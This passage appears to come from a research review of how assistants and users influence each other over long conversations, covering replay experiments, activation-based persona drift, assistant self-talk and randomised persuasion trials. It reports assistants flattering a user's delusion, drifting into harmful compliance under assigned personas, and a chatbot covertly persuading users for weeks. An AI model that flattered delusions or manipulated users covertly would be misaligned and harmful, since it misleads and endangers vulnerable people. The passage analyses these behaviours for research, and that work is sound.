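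If a company has withdrawn the original version, a replay shows how a newer one responds to an older one's words. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes such handovers with a simple equation. When system B continues a history that system A wrote, the expected change in B's performance, compared with B continuing its own history, is

Δ = μ + α_A + β_B

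Here μ is the average effect of switching, α_A is how much A's histories help or harm whichever system takes over, and β_B is how well B handles other systems' histories. If β_B is large for the newer version, a replay on it is weak evidence about the assistant the user talked to.

The most basic limitation is that the user's words stay fixed. Suppose a researcher edits the assistant's tenth reply so that it asks the beekeeper for rainfall records. A real beekeeper might have looked them up and lost interest, but in the replay the beekeeper keeps talking about a patent. Li and colleagues state that the effects they report exclude this kind of adaptation. This is not a problem for the very next reply, because the user has had no chance to react, but the replay becomes less realistic as it runs further past the edit.

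### The Assistant Axis

Replies can look similar even when the assistant processes them differently, so Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift using the AI system's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They had three open systems (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions both as themselves and as 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost. They then subtracted the characters' average activations from the ordinary assistant's to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the system is to its usual role.

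Three other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The assistants stayed within their usual range when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. This happened with all three assistants and all three simulated users.

To find which user messages were responsible, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 of them into embeddings and used these to predict the position of the assistant's next reply. The embeddings explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in that position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the assistant in its role. Messages that pressed it to reflect on its own nature, asked it to write in a particular voice or disclosed emotional distress were followed by replies further from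 that role. The embeddings explained only 10% of the variance in the change in position from the assistant's previous reply.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where it was before. But the two figures fit more than one explanation. If a message explained 65% of the variance in position, the assistant's previous reply had no effect, and successive messages pushed in similar directions (a correlation of 0.55), the message would explain about 10% of the change, as in the study. Alternatively, the assistant's earlier replies may matter a great deal and be reflected in the user's message, as when a user writes "you're still hedging." Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the message depends on the conversation so far. Rewriting the latest message while keeping the earlier replies would distinguish the two explanations. If the position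 does depend mostly on the latest message, the design with a fixed final question would miss much of the user's influence.

In another test, they gave the assistant a role and then made a harmful request in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The instruction to play the role could have caused both the distance and the harmful replies. For example, the assistant gave more harmful replies as a demon than as an angel, though the two are about equally far from its usual role.

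Replays provide stronger evidence that the position itself matters. Lu and colleagues repeated several conversations with exactly the same user messages, while stopping the activations from straying too far:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer of the system, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, an activation at 3 moves up to 5, and one at 7 stays where it is. The team set τ near the ordinary assistant's average and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

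In one original conversation, a user became convinced they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. They mentioned their family was worried, and Qwen called them a pioneer. In the replay, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. On a separate set of prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, the limit cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability.

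So drift along the axis helps cause harmful replies and isn't just a side effect of them. But the replays don't show whether the user or the assistant's own words produced the drift. The limit also changed the early replies, which gave the later ones a healthier history to continue. Applying the limit only to the last reply, after the original history, would separate its direct effect from the effect of that healthier history.

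Users can also bring an assistant back to its normal range. In another conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position dropped at once. A series of ordinary how-to questions then returned it to the normal range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but after these questions it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs. These results come from three systems that were not among the most capable available, and mostly from simulated users.

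### Replacing one speaker in a human dialogue

Unlike in these experiments, Blevins and colleagues could compare a language model's replies with what a person had written in the same place, because they started from dialogues between two people, taken from everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. The model read the first five turns and took over one speaker's part from the sixth turn on. The history kept the model's own replies and the other speaker's original lines.

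They scored how closely each reply matched the turn before it. For length and for the rates of function words, the score was

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the values for the two turns. A reply of 12 words to a message of 8 scores 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. They compared each reply with the line the person had actually written and with a random line from the same collection.

Testing 16 language models on three collections gave 48 comparisons. The models' replies matched the previous turn's length significantly better than random lines did in 39 comparisons, and better than the human lines did in 30. They also reused more of the previous turn's words than random lines did in 41 comparisons, and more than the human lines did in 38. Versions trained to follow instructions generally matched the previous turn less closely than versions with only basic training, although they repeated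 more names.

A language model can get a good match score without adapting. Two turns that both lack words like "some" and "many" match perfectly, so a system that rarely uses such words will often score well. Blevins and colleagues think this explains part of the apparent over-matching on those words.

They also compared the language model's first reply with each of the five turns before it. On most measures, the reply was more similar to the earlier turns of the speaker the model had replaced than to the other speaker's turns, and the same was true of the human line. Since a person wrote those earlier turns, the model again seems to have been influenced by the text in the assistant's place.

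The dialogues became less natural as they went on, because the seventh turn, for example, was a person's answer to the original sixth turn rather than to the language model's replacement. The comparison with the human line is therefore cleanest at the first replaced turn. Because nobody edited the other speaker's words, the study measures similarity, some of which must come from the topic. Rewording the fifth turn and generating the sixth again would show how much of the similarity comes from influence.

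### Drift with no person present

Researchers can also remove the person and see whether the assistant still drifts. In 2024, researchers found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted within eight rounds of talking to itself, a result now mainly of historical interest. They suspected that the system prompt carries less weight as the conversation grows, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer systems from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found no common threshold for drift. A closer look at when drift began showed that some systems drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the history to save space did not reliably undo the drift.

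In one of the tasks in which Dongre and colleagues saw drift level off, a system had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points, while a scripted user asked for a more conversational tone, then a personal anecdote, and so on for eight turns. They describe the divergence from their reference as

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g is a pull that depends on the current level, η_t is random variation and δ_t is the effect of a reminder of the original goal. Divergence settles where the pull and the reminders cancel out on average.

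The fitted numbers support this account only weakly. In the linear version of the model, each turn multiplies any departure from the stable level by 1 + b, where b is the fitted slope, so a slope of −0.5 would halve the departure. Several of the published slopes are close to −1, the value expected if scores were unrelated from turn to turn. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders the slope is −2.44, so a departure of 1 becomes −1.44, then about 2.1, and keeps growing. Taken literally, that equation has no stable level, even though the paper reports one of 17.6. Reminders also raised the estimated level for LLaMA-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7. Estimates from eight-turn conversations are bound to be rough.

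Some of this drift is also just obedience. The user asked for an anecdote, and a system that supplied one moved away from the original goal by following the latest instruction. The user in this task is the source of the pressure but can't respond to the result, so the task leaves out any feedback between the two. The paper's other experiment concerns simulated customers, not assistants. (Simulated users drift too, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that they move out of the user's role as turns accumulate.)

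*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* has assistants debate each other on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When an assistant talked to a copy of itself, its final messages ended up in a characteristic region of the embedding space, whatever the topic. The paper calls these regions attractors, after the states a physical system settles into. The distance from each assistant's attractor to the nearest other one was greater than the typical spread within its own. The attractors also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend.

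The researchers then paired different assistants and measured how far each moved toward its partner's region. Suppose that, on a line, assistant A ends at 0 when it talks to its copy and B ends at 10 when it talks to its own. If A ends at 4 when it talks to B, its pull toward B is 4/10 = 0.4. If B ends at 8, its pull toward A is 2/10 = 0.2, so B has influenced A more than A has influenced B. In the real debates, Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Across 17 pairings, the partners ended 23.6% closer together than they would have after talking to their copies. They also moved a long way in directions unrelated to this line, so pull measures only part of a partner's influence.

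Assistants picked up habits as well as positions from their conversation partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and other assistants did so more when they talked to it. Some assistants' opinions moved toward neutral whichever side they had to defend, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

Because the researchers chose the partners, these differences are effects of the partner rather than of who chose to talk to whom. They show that an assistant can drift a long way with no person involved, so drift in a chat with a person isn't enough to show that the person caused it. If an assistant's late messages to many different users resemble those it writes to a copy of itself, its own tendencies are a likely cause of the drift.

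But subtracting the drift in these conversations from the drift in a human chat doesn't isolate the user's influence, because a copy playing the user also influences the assistant. Its influence is probably unusual, since it returns the assistant's own habits to it at every turn. According to research that the paper cites, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, whereas a human user would probably have changed the subject.

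## Randomised trials of what assistants do to users

Researchers have to give different assistants to different people to learn what an assistant does to a person, because replays can't show this. If a coin toss decides whether each beekeeper gets a warm or a plain assistant, the two groups will on average start out alike, even in traits that nobody recorded. A later difference between the groups then comes from the assistant or from chance, and a large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation.

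### What each comparison isolates

What such a difference means depends on what the comparison group received. Suppose that a trial randomly divides beekeepers into three groups and measures how far their belief in the humming hives rises on a scale from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

| What the beekeeper gets | Average rise |
|---|---|
| An assistant that answers the beekeeper's own messages | 1.5 |
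| Replies that an assistant wrote to another beekeeper | 0.7 |
| No assistant, only a notebook | 0.3 |

The middle group is a yoked control. Each beekeeper in it receives, in order, the replies from one conversation in the first group, whatever the beekeeper types. (The term comes from animal experiments in which two animals get the same shocks or rewards, but only one animal's behaviour controls them.) These beekeepers read the same praise and the same facts about air pressure as the first group, but nothing they write can change what comes next. The total rise of 1.5 then has three parts:

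- Without an assistant: 0.3
- Content of the replies: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4
- Adaptation to the user: 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8

The first part is how much beekeepers change their own beliefs by thinking about hives for an hour, plus any effect of answering the same question twice. The second is the effect of the assistant's words on someone who can't influence them. The third arises only when the user's words change the assistant's replies and those replies then change the user, so neither speaker produces it alone. A trial that compared the first group with the notebook group would find an effect of 1.2 but would not show whether feedback between the speakers contributed to it.

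Splitting an effect this way takes many participants. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points and each group has 100 members, the difference between any two groups has a 95% margin of error of about 0.55 points. The adaptation effect of 0.8 would be distinguishable from zero, but the content effect of 0.4 would not. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take nearly 800 people per group.

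The yoked group has a weakness too. A beekeeper who asks about swarming and gets an answer about rain gauges may dismiss replies that would have been convincing in their proper place. The 0.7 would then be too low, and part of the apparent adaptation effect would really be due to the confusing conversation. Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing beekeepers whose opening messages are similar and by keeping the conversations short. They can also ask users how responsive the assistant seemed. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a trial of companion chatbots, included a question on whether the chatbot's style seemed to adapt to the way the participant was talking. A less disruptive alternative is to have a second language model reword each user message neutrally before it reaches the assistant, so that the assistant can still answer the question about swarming but can't match the user's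 excitement.

A fourth group could read a static text. If the text is a transcript of another beekeeper's conversation, comparing this group with the yoked group measures the added effect of writing messages and waiting for replies when the messages don't affect the replies. Comparing it with the notebook group measures the effect of reading the arguments.

An assistant with neutral instructions is not a good substitute for the notebook as a control, because it can also change opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked by voice with assistants that pushed them towards one of two opposing views or gave no direction. Opinions were measured on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Relative to a control group, the "not far enough" assistant moved opinions by −0.96, the "too far" assistant by 0.38 and the non-directive one by −0.37. If the non-directive assistant were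 the baseline, the "too far" assistant's effect would be 0.75, about twice as large. By contrast, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary informational conversations had no effect, though assistants explicitly steered to argue for a side did persuade people. A control assistant's instructions can also allow it to influence users. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised assistants, the control prompt told the assistant to introduce a new perspective if the user seemed to be running out of things to talk about.

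### Conversation against text

Several trials have compared a conversation with a static message, mostly on political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a political statement 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than a static message written by the AI. For GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the static messages had an effect of about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the effect of the conversations. Argyle (2025) also found that four kinds of persuasive AI changed attitudes. It found no evidence that interaction or tailoring to the individual had much more effect than one generic message, though some studies could miss a gain as small as three points.

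Neither comparison isolates adaptation, because a conversation usually contains more text and more arguments than a single message. The amount of information seems to matter. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with canvassers and champion debaters in a series of experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, but after coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human response speed and message length.

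Another way to find out what makes an AI persuasive is to change one feature of the conversation at a time. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. With the ordinary version, belief fell by about 11 points, a figure implied by the published differences. It fell by 11.6 points when the AI had no instruction to persuade and only provided relevant facts and counterarguments, by 13.8 when the AI's replies were roughly half as long, and by 9.1 when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. None of these changes detectably weakened the effect, which suggests that most of it came from the evidence itself. The trial can't rule out smaller contributions from other features, because the interval for the facts-only version includes an effect 3.7 points smaller than the ordinary version's, a reduction of about a third.

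### A trial that measured both speakers

Most trials measure only the person. Jiang and colleagues measured the assistant's opinion as well. They recruited 266 American adults and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. They then assigned people at random to three groups:

- The control group read a static statement opposing their view, and could search the web.
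- The standard group debated the topic with GPT-4o, which had instructions to oppose their view.
- The personalised group did the same, but the assistant also had their demographic details, their answers to survey questions and their initial argument.

Debates lasted at least ten minutes, and participants had to send at least five messages. They rated their agreement before and after on a nine-point scale, which the researchers compressed to five points. At the end the researchers also had the assistant rate its own agreement, given the conversation. The table shows the average absolute change, |after − before|:

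| Group | Person | Assistant | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 0.747 | 0.000 | 83 |
| Standard assistant | 0.869 | 1.190 | 84 |
| Personalised assistant | 0.927 | 1.476 | 82 |

The paper gives a final sample of 259, but the groups add up to 249. After adjustment for topic, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.122 points more with the standard assistant than with the static statement, and 0.179 points more with the personalised one. Neither difference was statistically significant, but given the standard errors (0.174 and 0.186), the effects could still be as large as about half a point. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted while the assistants' shifted substantially.

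The absolute measure makes the first half of that conclusion doubtful. Suppose half of the control group had moved 0.75 points toward the opposing statement and the other half 0.75 points away from it, while everyone in the standard group had moved 0.87 points toward the assistant. The signed averages would be 0 and 0.87, a large effect, but the absolute averages would differ by only 0.12.

The paper's other figures suggest that something like this may have happened. In the standard group, the average gap between person and assistant shrank by 1.750 points, from 3.464 to 1.714. Even if every change by an assistant was toward the person, the assistants account for only 1.190 points of that, so at least 0.56 must come from people moving toward the assistant. For the personalised group, the same calculation gives at least 0.42. The gap in the control group appears to have stayed almost the same,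 because the estimated reduction in the standard group relative to the control group (1.774) is nearly identical to the standard group's raw reduction. If the averages all cover the same conversations, people moved about half a point toward an assistant that debated with them and hardly at all toward a static statement.

The effect of about 1.2 points for the assistants is hard to interpret. The change in the control group is zero by construction, because a printed statement can't change, so the effect doesn't show how far the same assistant would have moved if the person had written nothing persuasive. Some assistants in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* drifted toward neutral whichever side they had to defend, with no person present. The assigned stance also left the assistants little room to move away from the person. The average starting gap was 3.464 out of a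 possible 4, so almost any change in the assistant's rating, including random variation, would bring it closer to the person.

Jiang and colleagues label each conversation by whether the user or the assistant contributed more to closing the gap between them. They call 44 conversations in the standard group and 45 in the personalised group "model-driven", meaning that the assistant moved more. We can't tell from this label why the assistant moved. To find out, the researchers could replay the debates with edited histories in which the user's messages contain no arguments.

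The researchers also examined which kinds of message preceded a change of stance. After an assistant asked about organisations or sources, people's next message showed a change in 83% of cases, compared with 50% after a logical appeal. But that analysis includes only the 73 participants who changed their opinion over the whole debate, so all its percentages are probably too high. The researchers also did not assign the strategies, and an assistant may ask about possible safeguards when a user has already begun to waver.

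### Randomising single replies

Researchers could test such a strategy by assigning it at random within the conversation. At every turn, the software generates two replies, such as a warm one and a plain one, and a coin toss decides which one the user sees. The effect on the next message is

average score after warm replies − average score after plain replies

A turn-level trial randomly makes each reply warm or plain, regardless of what the user has written, so a wavering user is equally likely to get either. Health researchers use a similar design, called a micro-randomised trial, in which a phone app randomly sends or withholds a prompt. Because each user provides many comparisons, a turn-level trial needs far fewer people than one that gives each person a single assistant.

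*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is the nearest example with AI assistants, though it randomised tasks rather than turns. Each participant completed ten decision tasks in random order. Before some decisions they talked to an ordinary assistant, and before others to one instructed to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning. They made the rest without an assistant. Every conversation began with a default message stating the task and the participant's leaning. This standardises the user's first contribution, which helps separate the user's influence from the assistant's.

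Carry-over is a bigger problem when a coin toss decides whether each single reply is warm. Suppose each warm reply raises the user's next message by 0.2 points, and 70% of any rise carries over from one message to the next. Comparing messages sent right after warm replies with those sent right after other replies will correctly give 0.2, because earlier warm replies are equally common in both groups. But a user whose assistant was always warm would end up 0.2 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.67 points higher. Researchers can estimate this total by adding up the effects of the latest reply and earlier ones, though the effects of earlier replies are smaller and harder to measure. They can seldom observe the total directly, since only one user in 1,024 would get ten warm replies in a row. Users may also find it odd when an assistant gushes in one message and is curt in the next, and their reaction to the switch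 would be an effect of the experiment, not of warmth.

Trials that give each person two assistants in succession can include a washout phase, a break for the first assistant's influence to fade. *Collective Voice* (2025), a field study of two chatbots for people recovering from eating disorders, included one. A single conversation leaves no time for such a break, and even between conversations it might have to be very long, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. Within a conversation, randomising the assistant's style in blocks of ten or twenty turns is a reasonable compromise, because the style stays steady long enough to feel normal and later blocks can still serve as comparisons.

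Dropout limits what researchers can conclude from a trial if users leave more often after one kind of reply. Suppose 200 users are randomly assigned, 100 each, to get a warm or a plain reply. After the warm reply, 98 write again, with an average enthusiasm of 5.2, and after the plain reply, 90 do, with an average of 5.0. The apparent effect is 0.2, but if the missing scores could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Because the replies were randomised, researchers can still firmly conclude that the plain reply caused some users to leave. Randomising the remaining users at turn 50 would still give a fair comparison among them, but would provide no information about those who left earlier.

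### Assigned conditions and chosen use

A randomised trial can also contain evidence that is not randomised. The best-known example is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or free choice, for nine combinations in all. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

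A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to.

The finding about the engaging voice is stronger evidence than the finding about daily use, because participants were randomly assigned to a voice or text condition but chose how long to use ChatGPT. By a rough calculation, with about 327 people per voice condition and initial scores that strongly predict final ones, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of about 0.1 standard deviations. The null result is therefore evidence that, under these particular conditions, the engaging voice didn't make people much lonelier than text did. Average daily use ranged from 1 minute to almost 28, and people whose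 month was going badly might well have talked to ChatGPT more. Controlling for loneliness on the first day doesn't solve this, because things could have started going badly in the second week.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, had reported benefits of voice. With daily use held fixed, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people with text. But the voice affected how much people used the chatbot. They averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Holding use fixed means comparing, for instance, someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes a day with someone who typed for six minutes a day. The second person is unusually keen for a text user, so the two are no longer comparable, even though they were assigned to their groups at random.

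Controlling for daily use may have reversed the sign of the difference in dependence. In the same regression, each unit of daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence. If the unit is a minute, as in the paper's plots, the engaging-voice group's extra 1.81 minutes would be associated with 0.10 × 1.81 = 0.18 points more. The overall difference between the groups would then be −0.11 + 0.18 = 0.07, a slight increase instead of a decrease. The same calculation for loneliness gives −0.03 + 0.03 × 1.81 = 0.02. Both differences are close to zero, in line with the revised version of the paper.

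ChatGPT may still affect lonely people despite the null result. Everyone in the trial used it, so the trial could not detect an effect common to all nine conditions. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the paper's first version notes that holidays or the season could explain this. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, lists the lack of a non-AI baseline among the things the researchers would change. It adds that 28 days may be too short and that assigning voices and topics may have reduced emotional use, which is mostly voluntary. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), another paper on the same trial, found that the benefit of AI support depended on people choosing it, though even unchosen support shifted their later preferences.

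In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, while a control group played word games. Both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. The study found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, but chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two. The evidence from assigned use is therefore mostly reassuring about short, moderate use by volunteers, while the worrying associations come from use that people chose. A trial that randomly encouraged some existing heavy users to cut down could help show whether their use causes those associations.

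### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Assigning people to a persuasive conversation also takes away their usual choice of whether to have it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, left that choice to users. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

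Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users argue about economic policy.

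An average over everyone in a group mixes two quantities, how often people meet the influence and what it does to them when they do:

effect of assignment = share of users exposed × effect on those exposed

For instance, the average of 0.034 could arise if the topic came up for one user in ten and moved those users by 0.34, or if it came up for everyone and the covert arguments had little effect. Either way, this policy would pose little danger, but the difference matters for someone preoccupied with one idea, such as the beekeeper, who brings up the hives in every session. Such a person would raise the topic far more often than users in the trial probably did.

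The covert chatbot also disagreed with its users, whereas the assistants in the delusion logs mostly agreed with theirs. On political questions, agreement seems to have little effect in the short term. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* compared conversations in which an AI was told to strengthen or weaken people's views with a non-political conversation. The weakening conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but the strengthening ones had no detectable effect. This is some evidence against the idea that praise alone raises conviction. However, many people have discussed housing or immigration for years, and praise may affect them differently from someone with a new private theory that no one has praised before.

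Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that results like Hackenburg and colleagues' have not carried over to ordinary life. Campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to highly persuasive AI, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of its effects outside studies. The field experiment is stronger evidence than this lack of observed effects, because outsiders would find it hard to notice covert influence on private chats.

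### Fixed styles

Trials can also vary the style of an assistant's replies while keeping their information the same. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), participants had to find an embassy on a map with the help of NAVI, a ChatGPT-based guide. They were randomly assigned either a friendly, supportive NAVI or a direct, task-focused one. Both versions revealed the same route step by step, and neither adapted its style to the user. A control group followed written instructions without a chatbot.

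People were more satisfied with the friendly version, and women, but not men, also completed the task more often with it. The control group had no such gap between women and men, so the map itself didn't favour either. But the friendly NAVI also repeated its instructions when someone seemed confused and sometimes mentioned a landmark, while the direct one offered no unprompted clarification. Some of the higher completion rate may therefore come from this extra help rather than the friendly tone.

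Derner and colleagues also found little sign that users copied either style. Their experiment tests cross-influence better than the WildChat studies do, because the assistant's style was fixed and so couldn't be a result of the user's own writing. But the conversations were short, at about six to eight exchanges. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured in longer chats (0.004 per turn), users would have become only about 0.03 more similar to the assistant in that time.

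A warm style can affect how people feel about an assistant within minutes. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Alessia Telari and colleagues in Italy. In the first, 163 people chatted for eight minutes with a warm, a factual or an unmodified chatbot, and the warm one produced more closeness and satisfaction than the other two. The second, with 158 people, varied both the chatbot's style and the depth of its questions. Deep questions increased closeness only indirectly, by leading people to disclose more and so to feel better understood. The style and questions were randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to disclose, so the evidence that disclosure made them feel understood and closer is weaker than the evidence for the effect of style.

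### Testing protection instead of harm

A trial that randomly assigned people to an assistant that endorses their delusions would answer the question most directly, but nobody should run it. Mehta and colleagues gave this as their reason for relying on existing logs.

Researchers have run similar trials with milder beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI was instructed to argue for or against the theory, and it could substantially raise or lower belief in it. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. This makes the experiments easier to defend, but researchers could not promise that a correction would work for someone in a delusional episode.

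In a protective trial, half of the users keep the ordinary assistant, and the other half get a version with a change that should reduce harm, such as less praise for untested ideas or a suggestion to ask someone else. Nobody gets a more harmful assistant than the ordinary one. If the protected group ends up less certain of an untested idea, such as that bees can predict storms, then the feature that the change removed was adding to the ordinary group's certainty. The trial measures only the influence that the change removes.

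Costello and colleagues tested one such change by telling the AI to provide only accurate information, which greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. Other trials try to protect users without altering the assistant. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short lesson before a persuasive conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The message cut persuasion by 28%, and people pushed back more during the conversation. But ChatGPT was correcting a misconception about economic policy, so the warning made accurate information less persuasive. Trials of such protections therefore need to measure their harms to users as well as their benefits.

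Most trials are too small to detect a change in the rate of severe harm. If one user in 1,000 developed a serious delusion in a year and a change to the assistant halved that rate (both figures are invented), researchers would need about 47,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a company with a large user base could run such a trial. A smaller trial would have to measure something more common, such as how confident users are in their own untested ideas, and monitor participants closely enough to step in when anyone in either group shows signs of losing touch with reality.

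## Why some users are moved more than others

Trials usually report an average effect, but the same average can come from very different effects on individuals. If a warm assistant raises users' belief in a doubtful idea by 0.5 points on average, it may have moved everyone by half a point, or one user in ten by five points and the rest not at all.

Susceptibility is how far a given amount of influence from an assistant moves a given user. If the influence is a warm assistant instead of a plain one, the susceptibility of user i is

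s_i = U_i(warm) − U_i(plain)

where U_i(warm) is the score the user would reach with the warm assistant and U_i(plain) the score with the plain one. Nobody can observe both for the same conversation, so estimating s_i for one person takes repeated comparisons.

### Starting level, use and treatment

A user with an extreme belief may have started with one. A beekeeper who goes from 8 to 8.5 ends up surer of the idea than a teacher who goes from 2 to 5, but the assistant may have had more effect on the teacher. People who start high also have less room to rise. In the latest version of the study of canvassers and champion debaters, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 percentage points among people who started with fairly low agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those at the 75th.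 The team notes that limited room for change may explain part of the difference.

Heavier use can also be mistaken for greater susceptibility. If each conversation moves a user by 0.1 points, a user who has 30 conversations will move 3 points and one who has three will move 0.3, though both respond equally to each conversation. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* points out that an existing psychiatric vulnerability may lead to intensive chatbot use. People with such a vulnerability could then be harmed more without being more susceptible to any one reply.

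*Tailored to you* re-ran its analyses with participants' general frequency of AI use as an extra predictor, and no effect of the assigned assistants gained or lost significance at the 5% level. Outside use therefore probably didn't distort the average effects, but this check doesn't test whether heavy users responded more strongly. Testing that would require adding the product of use and assigned assistant to the equation.

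Finally, some users may get a more agreeable assistant because of how they write. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that emotional messages may draw more flattery and sceptical ones less. Two equally susceptible users would then drift by different amounts. Audits can look for such differences, but they need plenty of data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how chatbots respond to older and younger users in the same conversational state. In one state, GPT-4.1 was 37 percentage points less likely to give a certain type of response to older users, and in another it was 11 points more likely. These estimates are rough because the groups numbered only 53 and 58.

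### Estimating one person's susceptibility

A turn-level trial can estimate one user's susceptibility by comparing their average scores after randomly assigned warm and plain replies. In an invented example, true susceptibility averages 0.4 across users, with a variance of 0.09. Each user's conversation has ten replies of each kind, and their scores vary independently around their usual level with a standard deviation of 1. The error variance of each user's estimate is therefore 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2.

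The reliability of the estimates is the share of their variance that is real:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

With one conversation per person, the reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.2) = 0.31. Ten conversations per person reduce the error variance from 0.2 to 0.02, so the reliability rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.02) = 0.82.

An unreliable score needs shrinkage, a correction that moves it toward the average:

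best estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

If the beekeeper scores 1.2 in a single conversation, the best estimate of their susceptibility is only 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.65, because a score that high probably owes something to luck. The table compares the two cases, assuming that susceptibility and errors are normally distributed:

| | One conversation | Ten conversations |
|---|---|---|
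| Reliability | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Best estimate for a user who scores 1.2 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Members of the top-scoring tenth who really belong there | 36% | 70% |

The example also assumes that susceptibility stays the same over the ten conversations. A user who notices the flattery in the third conversation may respond differently in the tenth.

Models with random slopes estimate three things together: the average effect, how much the effect varies between people, and each person's own effect, pulled toward the average. Mehta and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the delusion logs, and the assistant's effect on the 19 users had a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Differences in what the users talked about may explain some of that variation.

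Hackenburg and colleagues' data show how unshrunken scores can mislead, although the scores describe persuaders rather than the people being persuaded. The team made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were. Without shrinkage, three seemed to beat the AI at the 5% significance level, but about 16 would have done so by luck if all the humans had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. After shrinkage, the best human moved opinions by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

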